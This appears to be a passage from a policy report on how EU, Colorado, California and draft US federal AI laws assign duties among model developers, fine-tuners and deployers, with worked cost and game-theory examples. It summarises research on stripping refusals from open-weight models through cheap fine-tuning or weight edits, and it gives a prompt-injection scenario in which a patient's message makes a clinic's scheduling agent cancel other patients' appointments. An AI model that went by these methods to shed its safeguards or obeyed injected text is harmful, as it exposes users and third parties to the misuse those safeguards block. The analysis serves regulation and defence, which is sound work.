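Suppose L publishes model M as a general assistant, and F retrains it to rank patients for a scarce treatment and markets it to Colorado hospitals. Under Colorado's law, F is a developer and L is not, however little computing F used. This seems fair, since F chose the use. But the actual-knowledge rule also gives L a reason to learn as little as possible about who builds on M. L can protect itself further with an acceptable use policy that forbids using M for consequential decisions. The law does not cover a general conversational tool with such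 a policy if its maker neither intends nor markets it for those decisions. L cannot, however, enforce the policy on copies that run on other people's computers.

### Collectives, anonymous accounts, new labels and hosts

These definitions work best for a company with a name, an address and a product, and a good deal of open-weight development looks different.

If forty volunteers in a dozen countries train a model on donated computing time, the European Commission would usually treat the group's coordinator as the provider, or possibly the group itself, depending on the facts. An unincorporated group can still be a provider, because the Act's definition includes any "other body". But if the volunteers have no coordinator, an authority may have to choose between the person who started the project and the person who uploaded the files. Volunteers who sell nothing can also argue that their activity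 is not commercial and so they have placed nothing on the market. Most people would probably welcome that outcome for a student project, but it is harder to defend for a model as capable as N.

An anonymous uploader may fit the definition of a provider, at least if a username counts as the uploader's own name, but an authority would not know where to send a notice. An honest foreign company will appoint a representative, but someone who is hiding will ignore that requirement, and the open-source exemption frees many uploaders from it. In practice, an authority would have to start with whatever account details the host holds.

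Suppose Company B downloads M, renames it B-1 and uploads it again without changing the weights. If M were a high-risk system, such as software that sorts job applications, the rebranding rule in Article 25 would make B its provider. But M is a model, B neither developed it nor had it developed, and L had already placed it on the market. On a literal reading, L therefore remains the provider of B-1. The Act has no explicit rebranding rule for general-purpose models, even the most capable ones.

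Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests a different answer where the company has also modified the model. It draws on the Blue Guide, the European Commission's general manual on EU product rules, to argue that a licensee who places a modified model on the market under its own name takes over responsibility for it. If that is right, F becomes a provider simply by uploading its medical version under its own name, as modifiers on Hugging Face routinely do. That would be far stricter than the Commission's position, stated in its published answers to common questions, that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Orrick's reading is therefore unlikely to guide enforcement for now, though a court could still adopt it.

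The Commission's guidelines describe almost exactly H's situation. When a developer uploads a model to a repository run by someone else, the developer is the provider, so H is not. H is not a distributor either, because the weights are not a system. The status of a cloud company that runs M for paying customers is less certain. If it adds a chat window and its own brand, it becomes the provider of an AI system with L's model inside. If it sells only bare access to M, it supplies the model in the EU but is not the first to do so, and the Act gives it no clear role. Under Colorado's law, the words "offers" and "licenses" could make the cloud company a developer if it marketed M for screening tenants, but probably not if it rented out general access.

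### The one-third rule

F changed M's weights, which raises the question of whether F has made a new model with a new provider. The AI Act recognises that people may turn one model into another by fine-tuning it, but does not specify when the modifier becomes responsible. The European Commission filled the gap in its July 2025 guidelines. In its view, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, it uses computing:

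training compute of the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

M took 3×10^25 FLOP to train, so the line for anyone modifying it is a third of that, or 10^25 FLOP. (It equals the EU's systemic-risk threshold only by coincidence.) F used 10^22 FLOP, which is a thousandth of the line.

F trained all 400 billion parameters, so each token took as much computing as it had when L trained M. F's 10^22 FLOP was enough to train on about 4.2 billion tokens, or the text of some 30,000 books. To reach the line, F would have needed about 4.2 trillion tokens, a third of what L used to create M. On the assumptions in the previous section, including a price of $2 per chip-hour, F's computing cost about $11,000, and reaching the line would have cost about $11 million.

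The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a large model on a given amount of new text takes more computing than training a small one on it. A fixed threshold would apply to people who make modest changes to large models but miss those who make sweeping changes to small ones.

If a modifier cannot be expected to know how much computing the original model took and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3×10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. F would be below both figures.

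Under the substitute figures, a developer's secrecy can give a modifier a legal duty. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP, just under the systemic-risk threshold, and a modifier adds 10^23. If the modifier knows the original figure, it is well under its limit of 3×10^24, a third of that figure. If the developer kept the figure secret and the modifier cannot work it out, the limit falls to 3.3×10^22 and the modifier counts as a provider. Many more firms could have been affected under an earlier proposal. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission's working paper had proposed 10^22 as the indicative threshold for general-purpose models. A third of that is 3.3×10^21, which even F's modest training run exceeds.

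A modifier who crosses the threshold must provide technical documentation only for the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. It must also appoint a representative if it is outside the EU and no exemption applies. If the original model posed systemic risk, as M does, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission justifies this by arguing that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen what such a large modification would do.

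L would still be responsible for M itself. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that both the modifier and the original provider may have duties. It can also be unclear who modified the model. If F had used a fine-tuning service on L's machines, the Commission would look at factors such as who controlled the weights, and L might be the modifier of its own model.

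### Cheap changes that matter

The one-third rule assumes that a modification's effect on risk grows with the computing it takes. That is reasonable for teaching a model a large body of new material, but it fails for several common changes. The table applies the rule to M, using invented but plausible sizes.

| Change to M | FLOP | Computing cost at $2 per chip-hour | Share of the one-third line |
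|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on 4.2 trillion tokens | 10^25 | $11 million | At the line |
| F's medical training, 4.2 billion tokens | 10^22 | $11,000 | 1/1,000 |
| 30,000 expert questions of 1,000 tokens each | 7×10^19 | $80 | 1/140,000 |
| 1,000 short examples of obeying harmful requests | 10^18 | Under $2 | About 1/10 million |
| Averaging the weights of two versions of M | 10^12 | Negligible | About 1/10 trillion |

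The figure of 30,000 questions is the number used to develop CoCounsel, the legal assistant. A similar effort by specialists in another field could change what a model is good for while using less than a hundred-thousandth of the Commission's compute threshold. Most of the expense would be the specialists' time, which the Commission's rule does not count.

Removing safeguards is cheaper still. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, undid its refusals. That model is long out of date, and OpenAI hosted it, so the company could have blocked the training. Nobody can block training on a downloaded model, and removing its refusals may not even require training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*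 (Arditi and colleagues, 2024) suppressed refusals in 13 open-weight models by finding a pattern in each model's internal activity and editing the weights to cancel it. Changes like these add little or nothing to what a model can do, but they let more people use the abilities its safeguards had blocked.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, most simply by averaging them number by number. People use it to give one model the strengths of several specialised versions. Averaging two versions of M requires no training, only one addition and one division per parameter, or about 10^12 operations. Suppose one version no longer refuses requests and another has had extra training in chemistry. Their average might have both properties, one or neither, and only testing would show which.

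Another problem arises when several companies modify a model in turn. The guidelines compare the computing used for a modification with that used for the original model, and they do not clearly provide for adding up the work of unrelated companies. Under a literal reading, four companies could each add 9×10^24 FLOP to M and together use more computing than L did, without any of them reaching the threshold.

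The Commission could deal with some of this, because the one-third figure is only indicative. The underlying test is whether systemic risk has changed significantly, and the Commission could argue that removing M's refusals meets it. But it has given modifiers little warning that it might. Its published answers describe the exceptional cases as "specifically" those above one third, and *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) criticises the guidelines for leaving "significant change" vague. A firm that stayed at a thousandth of the published figure would have good reason to complain if the Commission called it a provider.

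### California's vetoed alternative

California's legislature tried a different approach in Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Its term "covered model derivative" included an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy altered by means other than fine-tuning, a copy combined with other software, and a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model.

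Up to that point, the original developer's duties extended to derivatives. Before releasing a model, it had to take reasonable care to prevent both the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling critical harms, such as mass-casualty attacks. The bill therefore made removed safeguards and merged weights the original developer's responsibility, while the EU's guidelines mostly do not address them.

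M is too small for SB 1047, but suppose L had trained a successor with 1.2×10^26 operations. If F had modified it using 10^22 operations, the result would have been a derivative, and L would have had to consider beforehand what people like F might do. Responsibility would have passed to a modifier at 3×10^25 operations under the bill, compared with 4×10^25 under the EU's rule, which sets the threshold at a third of the original computing. The bill's threshold was lower than the EU's for every model the bill covered, and the difference grew with the size of the model.

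The bill's treatment of derivatives was one of its most disputed parts. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in August 2024 that it was unfair to hold the original developer liable for misuse, because no developer can predict every use of its model. The objection is strongest for open weights, since L cannot supervise or recall what others make from M. The bill's supporters could answer that some alterations are entirely predictable. L can be sure that someone will remove M's refusals, even if it doesn't know who, and it can test a stripped version before release for very little money. The bill required reasonable care rather than a guarantee, which fits the distinction between predictable and unpredictable changes fairly well.

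In his veto message, Newsom instead argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller ones that are just as dangerous. California's later statute, SB 53, kept a compute threshold but dropped the category of derivatives.

### The case for a high line

The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold, which it says allows the vast majority of developers to build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. Many models on Hugging Face are small alterations of others. If everyone who altered a model became a provider, thousands of small firms, students and hobbyists would owe a regulator more documents than it could read. Modifying M would be especially unattractive, because F would inherit the duties for systemic risk after spending $11,000 on computing. F might reasonably choose a less capable model, or a closed one whose developer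 handles the paperwork.

The original developer also knows far more about a model's training and testing than someone who later modifies it. A rule that shifted responsibility to the modifier after a minor change would place it on the party less able to bear it, and would let the developer avoid responsibility for the model's faults as soon as anyone retrained it.

But a high threshold leaves nobody responsible for recording changes that fall below it. Orrick observes that nobody might update the model's documentation in these cases, even though fine-tuning on new data can give the model different biases and risks. The guidelines seem to imply that the original provider remains responsible for compliance, including for changes it did not make. L cannot usefully carry out that duty, because it may not know that F's version exists.

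D might recover some of the missing information through Article 25, but only if its system is high-risk. In that case, D and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical help that D needs. The Act exempts most free and open-source components from this requirement, but not general-purpose models. The requirement makes sense for a supplier and a customer who negotiate a sale, but D may have downloaded F's version without either company knowing the other.

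The criterion for when a modifier becomes a provider has probably not changed since 2025. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to 2026, giving 28 April in one passage and 18 July in another. But the Commission's page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), lists only the publication of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's July date is probably this one with the wrong year, and the 10^23 threshold it reports is the 2025 figure. The Commission acknowledged from the start that few modifications would meet the criterion. It called the rule "primarily forward-looking" and expected more modifiers to become providers as they used more computing power.

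Even if modifiers use more computing over time, a computing threshold will still miss removed safeguards and merged weights, which take almost none. Lowering the threshold would not help much either, because one low enough to cover a two-dollar training run would cover everyone. It would be better to keep the high threshold for the full set of duties and add a small duty that depends on the kind of change. Anyone who publishes a modified model could be required to name the original, describe the added data and disclose whether the refusals still work. F could do this in an afternoon. An anonymous uploader who had stripped the safeguards on purpose would ignore the requirement, but D would at least have a reason to distrust any model without this information.

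## Dividing duties between developer and deployer

A statute that names a provider and a deployer must also assign duties to each. Lab L, Firm F and Clinic D could all test Model M for dangerous dosing advice, but not equally well or at the same cost. Requiring all three to do everything would waste much of the effort, but if the law let them decide who should test, there might be no tests at all.

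### Control, information, cost and profit

Legislators usually give one of four reasons for placing a duty on a company: it controls the risk, it has the information, it can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, or it profits from the activity. Academics use similar criteria. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, starts from control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. He concludes that companies that train general-purpose models should owe duties of transparency and safety, while those that adapt or deploy them should manage the risks in their own setting. Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility by each company's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its ability to prevent harm, but would still hold the regulated user, here Clinic D, primarily responsible.

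Knowledge and control often belong to different companies. L knows M's weak points, but D decides whether a nurse reads each reply before a patient does. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that accountability is coherent only when the responsible party has both knowledge and control. Few companies in an AI supply chain have both. But knowledge is much easier to share than control. L can send D a list of M's known failures, but it cannot supervise D's nurses. So it makes sense to require L to tell D about those failures and to require D to act on that information.

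Cost is often a reason to give a safety task to the developer, because a safeguard built into a hosted model serves every customer at once, whereas each clinic has to pay its own staff. Profit is a weaker reason, because a company can earn a great deal from a product and still be unable to prevent a particular accident. Profit is a better reason to make a company pay for harm, since it seems unfair for the company to keep the income from a risky product while strangers bear the losses.

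### What each precaution is worth

Suppose that each year there is a one in ten chance of a series of dosing errors, across all the clinics that use M, that would cost patients $100 million. The expected harm is 0.1 × 100, or $10 million a year. L can run a filter that blocks dosing advice for $2 million a year, and the clinics can have staff check the replies for $1 million in total. A legislator who wants the smallest overall loss would compare:

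total = cost of precautions + expected harm that remains

The table gives invented figures, in millions of dollars a year, for M as a hosted model and as an open-weight model whose users often remove the filter.

| Precautions | Cost | Harm left if hosted | Total if hosted | Harm left if weights released | Total if weights released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| L's filter | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
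| Clinics' check | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | **5** | 5 | 8 |

If L hosts M, both L and the clinics should act, because even with the filter running, the clinics' check costs 1 and prevents another 2 of harm. A law that placed the duty only on the best-placed party would place it on L, and the total would be 6.

If L releases the weights, the clinics' check alone is best, with a total of 7. Adding the filter costs 2 and prevents only 1 of harm. Requiring the filter as well would make sense only if it were much harder to remove, so that the two precautions together left less than 4 of harm. Releasing the weights also raises the lowest achievable total from 5 to 7, and the benefits of releasing M have to make up for that difference.

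L may still owe the clinics a list of M's known failures after releasing M. The check reduces harm to 6 only if the staff know what to look for. Suppose that without the list they miss most errors, and harm of 9 remains. The total, including the check itself, is then 10, which is no better than doing nothing. If L can write the list for 0.5, the total with both the list and the check is 7.5. A duty to inform can therefore be worthwhile even when a duty to filter is not, and users have little reason to remove a warning.

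Patients bear all the harm in this example, so neither L nor the clinics would save money by preventing it, and the law has to give them a reason to act. But a regulator will rarely know these figures. L has the best evidence of what a filter costs, but also a motive to exaggerate that cost.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

The example assumes that L's precautions do not depend on what the law requires of D. In practice, L might take fewer precautions if it knew D had to make up the difference. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study this with a game between a generalist, which creates a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use.

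A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one or both companies. The companies then bargain over how to share the revenue. The generalist decides how much safety to build in, and the specialist either adds more or walks away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, safety is a single number, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds:

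generalist's profit = its share × final safety − (safety it builds in)²

specialist's profit = its share × final safety − (safety it adds)²

Suppose the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 to safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Final safety is 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the specialist alone. The generalist can stop investing in safety, because the specialist must reach 0.49 by itself to sell anything. The specialist does so for a profit of about 0.005, which is still better than selling nothing. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, so a badly chosen rule could reduce safety by up to a quarter. Setting the floor at 0.5 or higher avoids this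 reduction.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the game, some weak floor on the specialist backfires whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. The range of floors that backfire is wider when the generalist takes a larger share, as it might when a small firm builds on a large laboratory's model.

Floors on both companies can have the opposite effect. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, a third more than without regulation. A promise to reach these levels would not be enough, because once the generalist had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75. The generalist would then earn 0.125, less than it would earn without regulation. Legal floors prevent this, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. Laufer and colleagues found both effects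 again when they solved 49,686 games in which the companies also invested in performance.

The finding that both companies gain depends on customers paying for safety. A customer may pay for fewer dosing errors, but probably not for protection against a stranger's cyberattack. The model also assumes that a regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimum it sets, and that the specialist can never reduce safety, although F weakened M's refusals without noticing. The paper offers no evidence from real companies, so it cannot show how often rules backfire, but it gives legislators a reason to be wary of setting a low standard for deployers and none for developers.

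### Documents and high-risk duties in the EU

The AI Act places duties at several points in the chain. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must give companies that build it into their systems enough information to understand what it can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties. This information must include at least the model's intended tasks, its size and architecture, its licence, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not expressly include safety test results, although L could hardly explain M's limitations without them. The provider may protect its trade secrets. Some open-weight models are exempt, but M is not, because it is above the systemic-risk threshold.

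The provider of a high-risk AI system has the most duties. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its data, keep technical documents, design the system so that people can oversee it, and supply instructions for use. Before selling the system, it must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the product meets the Act's requirements.

Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, ensure any input data it controls are relevant, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

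This division dates from the Commission's first proposal in 2021. Engler and Renda (2022), in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act*, pointed out that the proposal placed nearly all responsibility on providers and "users", the earlier name for deployers, with far less on users. The Commission assumed that one company would build a finished system and sell it to another. Legislators added the separate duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

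In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It gives as reasons that technical standards were late and that national authorities and assessment procedures were not ready. It also softens a duty that providers and deployers share, so that they must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

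Because of the delay, L's duties apply well before deployers' high-risk duties. Article 53 has applied to new models since August 2025, so L must already provide documents to anyone who builds a system on M. But a hospital that uses such a system to sort emergency patients will have no high-risk duties under the Act for another year.

### Documents and notices in Colorado

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 focuses on passing information from the developer to the deployer and then to the person affected. It largely exempts clinics and hospitals covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, so an employer makes a better example than Clinic D. Suppose a software firm retrains M to rank job applicants and sells the retrained model to an employer in Denver.

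Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* sets out what each company must do. The software firm must describe the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses and limitations, and, as far as it knows them, the categories of training data. It must explain how to monitor the tool and review its results, and tell the employer about important updates. The employer must notify applicants that it uses the tool. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The applicant can then ask the employer to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a review by someone with authority to change the decision. Both companies must keep records for three years.

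The legislature removed the impact assessments and risk-management programmes that the 2024 act would have required. Neither company now has a general duty under the statute to make the tool safer or fairer. The law relies on the software firm not wanting to document a serious flaw and the employer not wanting to explain a bad decision. That may work when applicants ask questions, but many will not ask.

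The chain of documents also starts too late, because L does not count as a developer unless it knows about the hiring tool. The software firm only has to describe what it knows about M's training data, which may be very little. Colorado's attorney general tried to extend the chain in draft rules published in August 2026. According to Byte Back (2026), a "midstream developer" that builds another company's covered tool into its own product would have to make reasonable efforts to obtain that company's documents and pass them on. But M on its own is not a covered tool, so L would still have no duty to provide documents. The attorney general also asked for comments on who should be responsible when an outside vendor runs the tool for the deployer. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, another open question was whether the rules should specify what developers disclose about known limitations.

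### The lawsuit over Colorado's law

The duties take effect on 1 January 2027, but the state may be unable to enforce them. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* reports that Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 act in federal court on 9 April 2026 and the US Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later. On 27 April, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. The order bars the state from investigating or penalising violations that occur up to 14 days after that ruling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). As quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, the order also covers any law that replaced the 2024 act in the same legislative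 session, so it applies to SB 26-189.

Law firms disagree about when xAI had to file its request. Davis Wright Tremaine gives a deadline of 11 June, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* puts the filing after the attorney general finishes making rules. The second account fits later events better, since *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended.

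The rules were unfinished in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the attorney general had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. He objected that the promise was not binding and asked for a delay of at least a year. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the starting date.

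Only the attorney general can enforce the statute, and individuals cannot sue under it. If the court's order is still in force on 1 January, the Denver employer will be legally required to send applicants its notices, but nobody will be able to penalise it under the statute if it doesn't.

### A federal line between development and use

The draft Great American AI Act would use a similar distinction to divide authority between the federal government and the states. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it for comment in mid-2026 without formally introducing it. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, states could still apply general laws and regulate how companies distribute, offer and use AI products. In exchange, the largest developers would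 owe federal duties such as publishing a safety plan, reporting serious incidents and hiring a licensed auditor every six months.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) quotes the draft's definition of development, which covers what a developer does before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training or fine-tuning the weights, and deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. But a rule about use can also dictate how a company trains its model. For example, if a state forbids chatbots from encouraging self-harm, an operator may have to retrain the model to comply.

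Bullock expects courts to consider a law's practical effect as well as its wording. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court rejected a California restriction on meat sales because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law protected from state rules. He therefore thinks the draft would almost certainly override Colorado's statute. His argument seems more convincing for the developer's documents than for the employer's notices, which concern use. If a court struck down only the documents requirement, the employer would still have to explain the tool, but the developer would have no duty to give the employer information about it.

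The draft would also leave L's training of M and F's retraining of it outside its federal safety duties, which apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, over three times M's total. But it would bar state rules on the development of any model, so for three years no state could pass a law aimed specifically at either activity. Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the most advanced models, but believes its broad limits on state law would make it harmful overall if Congress passed it unchanged. It was still a discussion draft when he wrote in July.

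### When the information does not arrive

A duty to hand over documents mainly helps when a supplier is withholding information for commercial reasons, and even then trade-secret protection limits the duty. Reed and colleagues point out that a supplier may also be unaware of a risk it has created, in which case it has nothing to disclose about that risk.

A company can also arrange its business so that the duty falls on a customer who knows less about the system. Engler and Renda describe a contractor that builds a custom AI system for a bank. The bank becomes the system's provider by putting it into service, although the bank may not fully understand how it works. They warn that this could encourage software companies to sell custom work instead of finished products. The final Act reduces the problem by requiring a written agreement with suppliers, but the bank still has to know what to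 ask for.

Engler and Renda also wanted the law to discourage companies from building high-risk systems on models available only over the internet, because those companies could not "fully observe, let alone control" the result. This proposal conflicts with the cost example, in which hosting M makes L's filter far more effective. But D has to trust L's account of a hosted model's safeguards, whereas it could test downloaded weights as thoroughly as its skill allowed.

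A stricter law could forbid deployers to use a model for high-risk decisions unless they had its documentation. That would give suppliers a commercial reason to write the documentation, but would also rule out many models whose makers are anonymous or have lost interest. That loss would be reasonable in emergency medicine, but probably not in an office using a model to sort mail.

### Contracts that move the burden

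A large developer can write standard terms that make the customer responsible for every check and every loss, and a small clinic can usually only accept them or go elsewhere. Colorado restricts such terms. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a contract there cannot make a developer or deployer cover the cost of the other's own conduct, or shift liability for breaking the state's antidiscrimination law. The developer can still require the deployer to do most of the monitoring, or charge more for the risk it keeps.

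In 2023, the European Parliament proposed making unfair contract terms unenforceable when a company imposed them on a small firm supplying parts for a high-risk system. The final AI Act omits this rule and instead allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary template terms.

Banning unfair clauses may not be enough, because a one-sided statute can have much the same effect. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the floor of 0.49 removed nearly all the specialist's profit even though revenue was still split equally. The generalist gained because the law required the specialist to do the work.

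### Agents built from several suppliers' parts

An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, often using other companies' software, with little human supervision. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that agents strain the AI Act's assumptions that a system has clear limits when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards and that each company has a definite role.

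In one experiment, Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. An improved version did substantially better in Anthropic's own offices in 2025, but the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic, as the developer, could improve the agent, but only the newspaper, as the deployer, could predict how its own staff would treat it.

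Suppose Clinic D buys an appointments agent that a software company built by connecting M to a messaging service and a calendar. A patient sends a message telling the agent to cancel everyone else's appointments, and it does. L had documented that M follows written instructions, and the messaging company had documented that its service passes on text unchanged. Both documents were accurate, but neither company had warned what would happen if someone combined the two products.

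The software company chose the parts, so it is in the best position to test the combination. The AI Act would require such testing if the system were high-risk, which an appointments tool probably is not. Testing also gets harder as parts are added. Three parts form three pairs and ten form 45, not counting larger combinations. Reed and colleagues note that an agent can find new tools or recruit other agents while it works, so the software company may never have seen the combination that causes the harm.

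Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that disclosure duties do not solve this problem. Limits on what the agent may do are more promising, because they work even when nobody has predicted the failure. D could let the agent read the whole calendar but require a receptionist to approve any change that affects more than one patient. D can do this only if the software company has built that setting into the product. The law could therefore require the company that assembles an agent to provide such limits, and require the deployer to choose them and keep them switched on.

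## Setting duties for models released for download

Some duties that suit a hosted model no longer work once its developer publishes the weights. The developer can test the model, document it and choose its training data before release, but it cannot monitor, repair or withdraw the copies afterwards. Legislators have to decide which duties are still worth imposing on the developer, and whether to require more before release to make up for the duties it can't carry out afterwards.

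### Duties before and after release

| Duty | If L hosts M | If anyone can download M |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities | L can act on the results at any time | Results can prevent a release only if they come first |
| Document the model | L keeps one current version | Documents still help, but downloaders may rely on old ones |
| Leave dangerous material out of training | Limits what M learns | Still limits M, until someone trains it further |
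| Protect the weights from theft | Matters for as long as L hosts M | Matters only until publication |
| Monitor use | L can scan requests | L sees only what others make public |
| Correct faults | One repair reaches every user | Each downloader decides whether to install it |
| Withdraw access | L can block a customer or switch M off | L can close only its own service |

Tse and colleagues name three common safety measures that depend on lasting control of the model: checking who the customers are, screening what goes into and comes out of the model, and overseeing where customers use it. L can take these measures only while customers use M through L's servers. Labels on AI-generated content have the same weakness. A hosted service can put a hidden mark in everything it generates, but someone running M on their own machine can leave the mark out.

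A duty to report accidents is still partly useful, because L can report incidents it hears about even though it has no logs to check. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers also look for indirect signs, such as patterns of abuse on similar hosted models, but they accept that this does not restore the developer's ability to see how people use the weights. A law could reasonably require L to report the serious incidents it knows of. If the law required L to monitor every use of M, L could comply only by keeping the weights private.

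L might try to control M's users through its licence. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that only 21.2% referred to an acceptable-use policy. Standard open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, grant such broad rights that they often override a separate acceptable-use policy. Even where a policy is legally binding, the developer usually has no way to detect a breach. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

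Documentation is more promising because it can be distributed with the weights. Nearly all the models that Chae and colleagues examined had a model card, a page describing the model, but the safety sections often gave only general warnings that the model might produce harmful content. Clinic D would learn more from a list of the tests L ran and the failures L found. A documentation duty therefore needs to specify what the documentation must contain, or L could meet it with general warnings.

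### The EU's open-source exemption

The AI Act exempts some open models from part of its paperwork. According to the European Commission's published answers as of April 2026, a model qualifies only if its licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute it without monetisation, and its provider publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. Models with systemic risk do not qualify.

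Many downloadable models fail the exemption's licence condition. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights under a restrictive licence. A licence that allowed research but prohibited business use would also fail, even if anyone could download the files.

A provider can lose the exemption by charging for the model. Under Recital 103 of the Act, it can also lose it by making money indirectly, such as by selling technical support for the model or exploiting users' personal data. Placing the model in an open repository does not by itself count as monetisation. The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models support research and innovation and are transparent by nature. Charging for a model excludes some of the people who would examine it, and a company with paying customers can presumably afford the paperwork.

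The exemption frees the provider from having to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The transparency argument only partly justifies the exemption, because the weights do not show how the developer tested the model or what went wrong.

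L gets no exemption for M, however permissive M's licence is, because M's training compute is above the 10^25 threshold. L owes all the duties just listed and the extra ones for systemic risk, which include attacking M's safeguards to find weaknesses. The duty to keep the model secure covers M until its release, and any version that L keeps private.

Company R, which trained the small Model N on M's answers, would need only the copyright policy and the training summary if it gave N away under a suitable licence and the Commission had not designated N. If R started charging $10 a download, it would also need the documentation, and a representative if it were outside the EU, even though N would be no more dangerous than before.

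The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, because releasing a model openly does not make its dangerous abilities less dangerous. Recital 104 states that such a model's transparency and open licence are not sufficient reason to excuse its provider from the Act's duties. Outsiders may well find a danger in M's weights before L does, but by then the weights would already be public.

L can show that it meets its duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, or by other means that the Commission finds adequate. The Code's measures for providers of openly licensed models with systemic risk largely match the Act's requirements: evaluations, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release. It therefore encourages open-weight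 developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the companies that build on their models.

Neither the Act nor the Code gives developers a simple test for whether a model is safe to publish. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for this in 2025, so one company could do minimal evaluation and publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release.

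### Testing a model without its safeguards

Developers usually test a model as they intend customers to use it, with its refusals and filters working. Tse and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test for open weights, because people who download the model can remove its safeguards. They want developers to measure the most a skilled, well-funded group could get the model to do, by giving testers full access and letting them modify it.

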